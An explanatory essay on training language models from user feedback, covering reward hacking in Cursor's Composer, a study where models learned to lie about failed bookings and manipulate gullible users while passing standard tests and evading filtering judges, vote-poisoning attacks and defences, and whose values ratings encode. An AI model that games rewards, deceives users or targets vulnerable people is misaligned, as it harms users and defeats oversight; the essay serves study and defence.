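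Composer's training also led to reward hacking. The model has to write a valid command to use a tool, such as one that reads a file. Cursor initially discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model could avoid a bad score on a task it was likely to fail by writing an invalid command. Training made this behaviour more common until Cursor began counting invalid commands as failures. In another case, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Meta's thumbs-up classifier, by contrast, undervalued clarifying questions. How often a model asks questions can therefore depend on how the reward treats answers that postpone the work.

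Cursor argues that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, because people trying to get work done won't tolerate a model that cheats. That is plausible when bad code soon causes problems, but Cursor noticed the unnecessary questions through its own monitoring. Meta's users gave more hearts to a model that was less helpful and sometimes said goodbye for no reason. Users can't test a comforting reply the way they can often test code by running it.

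## Training on simulated users who can be manipulated

When Meta trained on heart reactions, it kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied what could happen if users' approval were the only reward. The researchers simulated the users because repeatedly training a chatbot this way on real people would be costly and could harm them. Most of the experiments, first published in November 2024, used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, which was small even then.

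### Four kinds of conversation

In the therapy-style setting, a user with a problem such as gambling, smoking or anger writes to a chatbot therapist. In the booking setting, the user wants to book a table, flight, hotel room or event ticket, but the chatbot's booking tool always returns an error that the user can't see.

In the action-advice setting, users are undecided about doing something risky, such as trying online gambling or skipping their medication. A separate model predicts whether each user goes ahead. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can lead them to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. In the political setting, users with one of four ideologies ask questions that hint at their views, and they prefer answers that match those views.

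Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and no training run used the same one twice, so the model being trained couldn't succeed by memorising particular conversations.

In each round of training, the model talked to thousands of users simulated by a second model, which also rated the answers from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. KTO, a training method that needs only such labels, then updated the model for the next round. Training continued until the ratings levelled off.

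### What the model learned

The simulated users became more satisfied in every setting. The table shows their average ratings when all of them rewarded the harmful behaviour.

| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Failed bookings | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice on risky acts | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political questions | 6.76 | 9.62 |

Before training, the model behaved well except in some of its advice on risky acts. Within a few rounds, harmful answers became much more common in all four settings.

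In the booking setting, the original model usually admitted to a technical problem, which users rated poorly. The trained model often claimed the booking had succeeded. It told one couple it had reserved a table for their anniversary, even though the restaurant's system was down and the error message included a warning against giving false information. It also learned to talk users out of booking, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

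In therapy-style conversations, the model encouraged drug use, violence and theft. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem how to take medication from work without anyone noticing. When users were undecided about a risky act, it left out the dangers, as when it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug probably wouldn't matter much. In the political setting, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

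Ratings are a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour changed. After training, the model was far more likely to persuade users to go ahead with risky acts they asked about, but their average rating rose by only about a point because they were already satisfied before training.

Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to the smallest models.

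### Targeting two users in a hundred

Many people who seek help with an addiction would prefer honest guidance to encouragement. The researchers therefore reran the therapy-style setting with two groups of simulated users. "Gameable" users rated answers highly if they validated the users' harmful plans, and the others did so if the answers discouraged those plans. Before each conversation, the model received notes about the user, much like a chatbot's memory of earlier chats. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

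Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated, the model learned to give them harmful answers while treating everyone else appropriately. The researchers illustrate this with two versions of a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. The two versions have the same message and history but different listed character traits. The model offered the independent version help with the causes of his anger. It told the gullible version that his family and staff were weak and that he should shout more.

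We would expect this from the mathematics of training. In the exact solution to the standard objective, each prompt has its own normalising factor, so the rewards on one prompt don't affect the best policy on another. If the notes are part of the prompt, the best policy for a gullible user is the same whether such users make up 2% of the population or all of it.

A real model has to learn the difference from examples, so its training still has to include enough gameable users. A post about the experiments, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, argues that the absolute number of these users probably matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris takes up far less than 5% of its training data. If that is right, a large service could have enough gameable users for a model to learn from even if they made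 up much less than 2% of its users.

The ratings also show why a developer could miss the problem:

| Model | Rating by gameable users | Rating by other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |

These figures imply that in a population with 2% gameable users, training on the mixture raised the average rating from 6.74 to 7.13. Gameable users account for only about 0.04 of that 0.39 increase. The developer would see a modest improvement, most of it from users who had received good advice. A model that encouraged everyone's harmful plans would have averaged about 1.6, so the training strongly discouraged indiscriminate harm.

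Random checks would also be unreliable. If the model harmed every gameable user and nobody else, 2% of therapy-style conversations would be harmful, and a reviewer who read 100 therapy-style conversations would have a 13% chance of finding no harmful ones. If therapy-style conversations made up only 2% of the chatbot's traffic, 1 conversation in 2,500 would be harmful, and a reviewer who read 100 random conversations from all traffic would have a 96% chance of finding no harmful ones.

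The model could learn which users to target without a label such as "gullible". In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable, and the researchers varied the clue that distinguished them. When gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the clue was gullibility. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

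The model could also tell users apart without notes. When the opening messages differed only subtly, it distinguished the groups poorly after one message but better after a second. When the openings were identical, it could rely only on how users replied. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users, but also in 20% of those with other users. Imperfect targeting can therefore harm people who never rewarded such answers.

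### Why standard tests showed little

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two of the sycophancy tests by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. One measures how far a model's accuracy shifts when the user suggests or rejects an answer, and the other is the feedback task. They also measured how often at least one of 25 completions of a sentence was toxic. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

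| Model | Sycophantic answers | Sycophantic feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-style talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-style talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Failed bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on risky acts | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original, because the test prompts contain no notes about a gullible user. The model that lied about bookings scored exactly the same as before, because the tests use quiz questions and comments on poems, which don't involve failed bookings.

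Harmful behaviour can spread to new situations without affecting standard tests. The model trained on risky acts also lied about bookings, although it had never trained on them, and its average score from simulated users in the booking setting rose from 2.91 to 7.68.

Tests that include the clues might detect more of the harmful behaviour. One reply to the post predicts that adding the gullible traits to the test prompts would reveal much more sycophancy and toxicity. Another suggests that companies could afford to run periodic tests with every user's stored memory, although these would probably miss some harmful behaviour. Real memories have an advantage over an invented gullible user because the clue might be as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

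Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasons before answering, it almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, in one case reasoning that the doctors were wrong. Training had not involved written reasoning, so the distortion came from rewarding the answers alone. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Their prompt also contained repeated requests for the model to justify its goals, which may have made the justifications more elaborate.

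### Adding safety data

The first remedy mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using either hh-rlhf or PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar public dataset. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly.

The test scores improved much more. For the model trained on gameable therapy users, adding hh-rlhf cut the score for sycophantic answers from 0.21 to 0.06 and the toxicity score from 0.18 to 0.04. A developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the remedy worked. The model probably learned to behave well on prompts similar to the safety data, including the test prompts, but kept behaving in ways the users rated highly on other prompts.

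### Filtering with a second model

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini judge the highly rated conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a simple instruction, a list of written principles and a five-point harm scale. They also used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and none solved the problem.

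In therapy-style talk and political questions, the judge detected most of the harmful answers, yet the model still learned to produce them. According to the post, the model may have extrapolated from the mildly harmful answers that passed the filter. For example, the judge might discard every answer rated above 2 on a harm scale from 1 to 5. If users consistently prefer answers at level 2 to answers at level 1, the remaining data still associate more harm with more approval, and training can push the model to levels 3 and 4. In therapy-style talk, the judge eventually rejected almost every conversation.

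Removing every harmful answer from preference data may therefore not be enough if the harmless answers that remain still favour the less careful option. A judge that recognises harmful answers could block them before they reach users, even if it can't stop the model from learning to write them. However, a therapy chatbot would be of little use if nearly all its answers were blocked.

Bookings and advice on risky acts posed a different problem, because the judge often failed to recognize harmful answers. Filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming to have made bookings, so it learned to discourage users from booking instead. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the error. The judge could see the error and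 had been told explicitly that hiding it was deceptive, but it still missed many such cases.

A user would eventually discover a false booking, but might never realise that the chatbot had talked them out of a trip to hide a technical fault. In his talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compared removing such behaviours one at a time to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each one disappears. He said that every remedy his team tried had failed. The paper's description, "only partially effective", is more accurate for the filters, which reduced harm in some settings.

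An audience member asked whether a company could identify users who can be manipulated and leave their ratings out of training. Carroll thought the model's reasoning might help find them, but the team had not tried this. Withholding users' notes during training would remove some clues about who these users are, although the model could still find others in the conversation. Neither measure would help with failed bookings, because no user can see the error.

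### How realistic the users were

The simulated users behaved as they did because the researchers had told them to. In the overspending conversations, the researchers prompted gameable users to want the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. In the booking conversations, they described the user as someone who "doesn't like errors". These instructions made harmful or dishonest answers the easiest way to earn a high rating, so the experiments can't show how often real users would reward such answers. "Manipulation" is a slightly odd word for the therapy-style results, since gameable users wanted validation from the start. It fits the booking results and the advice to undecided users better.

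Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to fail every time, or for risky acts to consistently turn out well. They wanted to show that harmful behaviour could emerge, not to estimate how common it would be. Their main defence is the 2% result, which suggests that a model may learn to target a small minority of real users who reward harmful answers, even if everyone else is sensible.

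This is a good answer for therapy-style talk but a weaker one for risky acts, where the researchers suggest that a model could pick out the users likely to enjoy the experience but did not test whether it would. The simulated ratings were also unusually informative. Every conversation received one, and gameable users rewarded the same kind of answer each time, whereas few real users leave ratings and their reasons vary. A model would probably need many more conversations to learn the same pattern from real thumbs-up data.

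For evidence from real people, the researchers cite a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, which found that RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions. They also note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging dangerous acts occurred on platforms that trained on user feedback. That link is suggestive at best, because companion apps may attract more vulnerable users.

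Later evidence supports the assumption that some real users reward harmful answers. OpenAI had to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update two months after the paper's last revision, and Claude conversations with disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But the problems Meta saw when it used hearts as feedback were much milder than those in the simulations, probably in part because Meta also used separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

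None of these studies tested whether a model had learned to single out susceptible users. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, which would be consistent with targeting, but a model with more information about a user's opinions could also flatter that user more without any targeting. A company could test for targeting by giving its model the same request with different users' memories attached, before and after training on ratings. If the answers became more harmful only with certain memories, that would be much stronger evidence of targeting than a change in average harmfulness.

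## Users who give feedback in bad faith

The simulated users who rewarded harmful answers did so because they liked those answers. Some real users instead vote dishonestly, praising an answer they know is false or offensive because they want the chatbot to repeat it. Ordinary raters mean well when they favor answers that agree with them, whereas a dishonest voter can pick a target and vote for it repeatedly.

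### Tay and BlenderBot 3

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to the public on Twitter, and took it offline within a day because it was posting racist and other offensive messages. Neowin, a technology news site, reported that some of the hateful tweets were users' own words, which Tay had repeated on command. Repeating them required no learning, although people often cite Tay as a chatbot that learned hatred from its users. Tay also wrote offensive replies of its own when users raised taboo topics, and it is unclear how much earlier conversations had shaped those.

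Meta was more careful with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and choose a reason for a thumbs-down. But Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that the model did not update while people were using it. Meta trained it in large batches, and the released version had learned from paid crowdworkers' feedback, not public votes, so a hostile user could provoke a bad reply but couldn't change the model for anyone else.

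*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta used the public votes for a later model, BlenderBot 3x. About 30% of participants had sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the chatbot, yet much of their feedback seemed genuine. In these hostile conversations, crowdworkers rated as good 81% of the chatbot's messages with a thumbs-up, 77% of those without a vote and 36% of those that users had marked as off topic. Hostile users' complaints therefore still helped identify bad messages, although their thumbs-up votes were of little use in judging quality.

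The researchers then trained reward models on different sets of labels and tested how well each model could tell good messages from bad and safe from unsafe.

| Training labels | Accuracy on quality | Accuracy on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Public votes | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Public votes without unreliable users | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered public votes | 89.2% | 87.6% |

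About 23,000 labels from crowdworkers were more useful than 94,000 public votes, although the quality test favoured the crowdworkers' labels because crowdworkers also supplied its correct answers. Adding the filtered votes to the crowdworkers' labels improved accuracy on quality by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on safety by 2.8 points. Meta made up for this by adding separate safety datasets. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses as good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

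### A few hundred votes from one account

BlenderBot's hostile users were mostly amusing themselves and scattered their votes across many subjects. A determined attacker would use every vote to promote one claim. *LLM Hypnosis*, a 2025 MIT paper by Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (revised in 2026), tested what such an attacker could achieve with an ordinary account. The attacker can only chat with the model and vote on the answers it generates, and votes for the false ones.

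The researchers mixed 200 bad-faith examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and used them for preference training, mainly on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One false claim was about an invented animal. In test questions that offered a true and a false statement about the animal, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% to 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed.

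These results suggest that one user can have a large influence even when there are many others. When the researchers mixed 100 bad-faith examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this happens because the bad-faith votes all push the model in the same direction, and votes on other subjects don't counteract them. For example, an attacker who casts 200 of a million votes casts only 0.02% of the total, but 80% of the votes on a subject that only 50 honest users have rated. Because few users vote, many subjects will have little honest feedback.

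The results also show that preference training can teach a model a false fact, contrary to the belief that it changes only the model's style. In a separate test, the researchers put false examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. The model then repeated the falsehood in 93% of its answers to open-ended questions.

Votes alone taught false facts much less thoroughly. On questions with two options, the model chose the false claim 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing, so it no longer reliably picked the truth but hadn't clearly adopted the falsehood. When it had to answer in its own words, it usually went back to what it had known before. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were in bad faith, only 16% of its open-ended answers contained the falsehood. With direct preference optimisation instead of KTO, the method used in the main experiments,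 the false claim appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. An insecure programming habit was easier to teach and appeared in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions. The researchers think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to overwrite what it knows.

Hillel and colleagues simulated the whole pipeline. They used a public dataset to represent the other users and trained on the bad-faith votes without any of the safeguards a company might have. They contacted major providers about the weakness but present no evidence that anyone has used it against a deployed assistant. Much larger models may also respond differently.

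### Limiting the influence of one account

The most direct defence is to cap the number of votes counted from each account. With a cap of ten, an attacker who wants 200 votes needs 20 accounts, so the cap's effectiveness depends on the checks on opening new accounts.

Dishonest votes can also distort Chatbot Arena, the site where public votes rank language models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated from simulations that lifting one model from fifth place to first would take about 3,100 dishonest votes. The attacker would have to submit some 206,000 prompts to cast them, because the target model appears in only a small share of comparisons. The site's operators knew of no real attempt. They already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and were adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests. These measures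 make an attack harder, but a patient attacker can still succeed.

A cap also discards honest votes from the heaviest users, who may know the product best. Capping each user's votes on a single subject would discard fewer of them, since honest people seldom rate the same claim 200 times, but the company would need a reliable way to recognise the same claim when it is worded differently.

Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a model. Researchers developed it to protect personal data, but it also restricts what a person can teach the model. In the simplest version, changing one record alters the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, a single vote can change a probability by a factor of at most about 1.1. But for 200 votes from one account, the limit is e^20, or about 485 million, which is too high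 to protect the model.

The guarantee therefore has to cover everything a user contributes. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results close to those of ordinary training, but it protects only single records and leaves the protection of whole users to future work. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reports that existing methods either protect users less as they contribute more, or add so much random noise that the model becomes much worse, and it proposes a method with a smaller error.

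Ideally, a training method would give raters nothing to gain by voting dishonestly. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that, with k raters, a model trained this way may give them on average only 1/k of the benefit of the best possible model. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about elections, which says that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two outcomes.

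As a compromise, the researchers estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median. If 101 raters value politeness to different degrees, one liar can move the median only as far as the next rater's value, however extreme the lie. Under some added assumptions, raters therefore gain little by lying. But each rater has to cast enough votes to reveal their preferences. In the researchers' error bound, doubling the number of raters means each must make four times as many comparisons to keep this part of the error the same. That might be feasible for paid annotators, but hardly for people who leave an occasional thumbs-up.

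### Requiring independent users to agree

A company could also ignore a vote until users who normally disagree have backed it up. Community Notes, the system that X uses to attach users' corrections to misleading posts, works on this principle. Its algorithm treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's bias × note's bias)

If a note appeals to only one political side, the last term accounts for its good ratings, so its estimated helpfulness stays low. X publishes a note if its estimated helpfulness is above 0.4 and its bias is between −0.5 and 0.5.

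Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the algorithm on ratings from 10,750 simulated users. Even when every rater was honest, it typically withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes. The system also filters out raters who often disagree with the final decisions. This worked when there were few bad raters, but it failed once about 12% of raters consistently voted helpful notes down. These raters had shifted the consensus that the filter used to identify them, and no helpful notes were shown.

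These bad raters were trying to suppress good notes. Truong and colleagues did not test whether a minority could get a false note published, which would be closer to the MIT attack. Requiring agreement is probably a better defence against false notes, because the attacker has to persuade people on both sides rather than just prevent a consensus.

The requirement is slow and discards a lot of data. On X, only 8.3% of notes were published, after an average of 26 hours. The loss would probably be greater for a chatbot, since usually only one person sees each answer. A company would have to show the same answer to several users or group answers that make the same claim. It would then have to discard votes on rare subjects, where few users could confirm them. Attackers also face the least opposition on those subjects, so it is hard to avoid losing this data.

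### Detecting unreliable raters

Alongside BlenderBot 3, Meta studied how to separate helpful users from trolls. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on 200 examples to recognise unsafe messages. Simulated users labelled about ten examples each. In the main test, half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

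To find the trolls, the researchers trained a model on part of the data and had it predict the labels of the rest. One method removed every label that differed from the prediction. Another counted these differences for each user and removed everything from users who had too many.

| Method | Error with half trolls | Error with only honest users |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 31% | 4% |
| Removing suspicious labels | 19% | 5% |
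| Removing suspicious users and labels | 12% | 5% |
| Removing all bad labels, using the true answers | 8% | 4% |

Looking at a user's whole record clearly helps, and when everyone is honest the filter lowers accuracy by only a percentage point. But only 54% of the examples that the best method removed were bad, so it discarded almost as much good data as bad. A filter that uses disagreement to detect bad faith may also exclude honest people with unusual views.

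None of the methods helped against "gaslight trolls", who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. The method that did best in the main test increased the error from 21% to 28%. Honest users had labelled few messages of this kind, so the model had little to compare the trolls' labels with. An attacker who votes only on an obscure subject would have the same advantage. Ju and colleagues found that user records helped with real BlenderBot conversations, but there they were looking for bad messages rather than dishonest votes.

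Other filters have had mixed results. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested one that discards unusual votes, and simulated attackers still raised their model's ranking by more than six places. Screening the text of training examples may work even less well. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most of the filters tested on crowdsourced data found none of the malicious examples. That attack was designed to extract private data, but a dishonest vote may be even harder to spot, because the text being voted on comes from the company's own model.

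Developers can also reduce the damage without trying to identify anyone. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a method that calculates how far each comparison would shift training if someone had reversed it. The method then removes or gives less weight to the K comparisons with the largest possible effect, where K is the most reversals the developer expects. This limits the harm whichever comparisons the attacker reverses. But the comparisons with the largest effect are those whose two answers differ most, and the model can learn a lot from the honest ones. The mathematical guarantee applies only to a simple class of models, and to attackers who reverse existing votes instead of starting their own conversations.

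### Checking what changed before release

If bad votes get through, a company can still catch their effects by comparing the new model with the old one. General benchmarks aren't enough, because their scores hardly changed in the MIT experiments. The company has to ask both models about the subjects that users voted on and look for answers that differ. It should use multiple-choice questions as well as open-ended ones, because the false facts showed up much sooner in multiple-choice answers.

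Hillel and colleagues call for better auditing but do not test a method. Most of the work would be separating changes caused by bad-faith votes from those caused by ordinary training. If an audit covered 10,000 claims and ordinary training changed the answer to 1% of them, staff would have 100 changes to investigate. They could check each one by retraining the model without the relevant votes to see if the old answer came back, but that would be expensive for a large model.

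Auditing also takes time. BlenderBot was trained in large batches, which left time for auditing, but a company that updates its model as often as Cursor does would have to automate nearly all of it.

### Keeping votes out of factual training

A company could use public votes to train only tone and style, and rely on experts or automatic checks for facts. Meta's researchers reached a similar conclusion about heart reactions.

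Honest mistakes are a reason to do this even if attacks never happen. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained very small models every night on the day's work that simulated users seemed happy with. In a customer-service test, the customers couldn't see whether the model had completed their request. A separate model read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the examples it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. In online shopping tests, where users could see what the model had bought, learning from their reactions worked much better, at least for the first two weeks.

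Separating facts from style is difficult in practice because one thumbs-up applies to the whole answer. The rule also doesn't cover the insecure programming habit, which was the most successful of the MIT attacks in open-ended use but is neither a false statement nor a matter of tone. Votes on code would need the same protection as votes on facts.

The company would also lose corrections from users who know more than its annotators. It could keep many of them by using votes to choose which answers paid reviewers examine, rather than as a reward. This would probably work best with complaints, since in BlenderBot's data even hostile users' complaints pointed to bad messages. An attacker could then waste the reviewers' time but couldn't decide what the model learns. However, the reviewers would have to be able to look things up, or they too could believe a persuasive falsehood.

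## Whose values the ratings carry

Ratings can skew a model even when every rater is honest. People disagree about questions such as abortion and gun control, so the answers that training rewards depend on who does the rating. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) investigated whose views models express by asking them questions from public opinion polls.

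### Comparing models with opinion polls

The researchers took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls, which record how 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats or people over 65, answered. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model assigned to each option.

They compared these probabilities with people's answers using the Wasserstein distance. This measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale of options, to turn one set of answers into the other. For a question with N options,

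similarity = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

The final score is the average over all questions, where 1 is a perfect match. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-option scale. A model that always gives the next option, "a fair amount", scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

The table compares davinci, an OpenAI model with pretraining only, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback.

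| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The pretrained model was closer to moderates and people on low incomes, and the feedback-trained model was closer to liberals and high earners. However, text-davinci-003 scored lower for every group in the table, including liberals. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, whereas people within any group disagree. For example, its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. Santurkar and colleagues describe its answers as close to a caricature of liberal opinion.

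The similarity score penalises such certainty heavily. If a group splits 60 to 40 between two options, a model that always picks the majority's option scores 0.6, while one that picks at random scores 0.9. Some of the pretrained models' advantage may therefore come from spreading their probability widely rather than from resembling Americans more closely.

The groups closest to OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled the crowdworkers the company described for InstructGPT, an earlier model. Those workers were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. But people over 65 matched poorly with all nine models, including those with no feedback training, so their scarcity among the raters can't fully explain the mismatch. AI21's feedback-trained model also resembled the pretrained models more than OpenAI's. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought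 its answers slightly closer to that group's but didn't remove any of the differences between groups.

### Political lean in newer models

The models from 2023 are obsolete, but later tests still mostly find a lean to the left, including in models' writing. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Röttger and colleagues, in which models' English texts on debated issues were closer to the views of US Democrats than to those of Republicans. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-played scenarios on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok, xAI's model, averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero.

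A model's measured political leaning can depend heavily on the test. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare candidates. As a group, the models were to the left of the average member of parliament. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real referendums, based on the government's summaries. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always refused, but most of the other eight agreed most with centrist and centre-right parties. Compared with the questionnaire, average agreement fell by 37 percentage points for the Social Democrats and 6 points for the centre-right FDP. Part of the drop came from replacing a four-point scale with yes or no, but a model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict how it voted.

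Grok voted no on 94% of the referendums and Mistral's model on 83%. Each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so the left–right scale doesn't capture this tendency. Mistral's model was also consistent across Switzerland's four national languages only half the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 98% of the referendums and in 92% of the close ones. It may have seen the results during training. If so, its votes are weak evidence of its political values. None of these tests isolates the effect of human ratings, because the models had been through every stage of training.

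### How pooling treats minorities

A reward model has to combine all the raters' choices into one score per answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The reward difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the base policy gives each answer half the time and β = 5, training multiplies the odds of A by about 7.6, and the model gives A about 88% of the time. People who are in the 40% minority on every question get their preferred answer only 12% of the time. This amplification could help explain why text-davinci-003 expressed majority views so uniformly, and it also makes a model's answers less varied.

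When there are more than two answers, a reward model may not give its highest score to the one most raters prefer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure used in elections. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can learn any scores, and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

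For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each alternative with 60% of raters, so its Borda count is 0.6. Answer B gets only 40% against A but 100% against C, so its count is 0.7 and it receives the highest reward. Pooling helps the minority here by favouring a compromise. But if the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A would have won. The choice of which answers to compare can change what a model learns even when every rater's preferences stay the same.

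Pooling can also do serious harm to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the students come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point of benefit each from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 10 points each. Users gain 1.2 points on average from the information, but an answer without it wins 80% of comparisons. If the model started out equally likely to mention the grants or leave them out, training with β = 5 would lead it to mention them in about one answer in a thousand.

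A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always work out the average benefit from comparisons alone. Asking raters how strongly they feel would supply that information, but it would also give more influence to people who hold extreme views or exaggerate.

### Who rates and where they live

Most preference datasets contain little information about the raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded their backgrounds, values and wishes for AI. In late 2023, each participant talked to models from a set of 21 and rated the answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects, where they expected people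 to disagree most.

The models' rankings varied with the participants' region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among people in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. The open model Zephyr did well on controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

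Regional differences in ratings may have causes other than values. Participants chose their own prompts, and most regions included only a few countries. Style also mattered, since people gave lower ratings to answers that refused to engage. But participants still disagreed when they asked nearly the same thing. Those who asked versions of "Does God exist?", for example, rated the answers differently.

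Kirk and colleagues then simulated small panels choosing one model for everyone. They drew the panels from census-matched samples of the US and UK populations and measured how well each panel's favourite suited the rest. Smaller panels more often chose a model that people liked less. In the US sample, panels of 100 men made worse choices for the whole population than panels of 100 people of both sexes. Panels of 100 white people chose models that suited the population slightly better on average but suited non-white people worse.

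In the US sample, the most popular model was participants' first choice only 45% of the time, with most people choosing among four models. So even a carefully recruited panel could not have found one model that most people preferred.

PRISM's participants were far from representative of the world's population. They all spoke English, worked through one online platform, and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

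### Raters under strain

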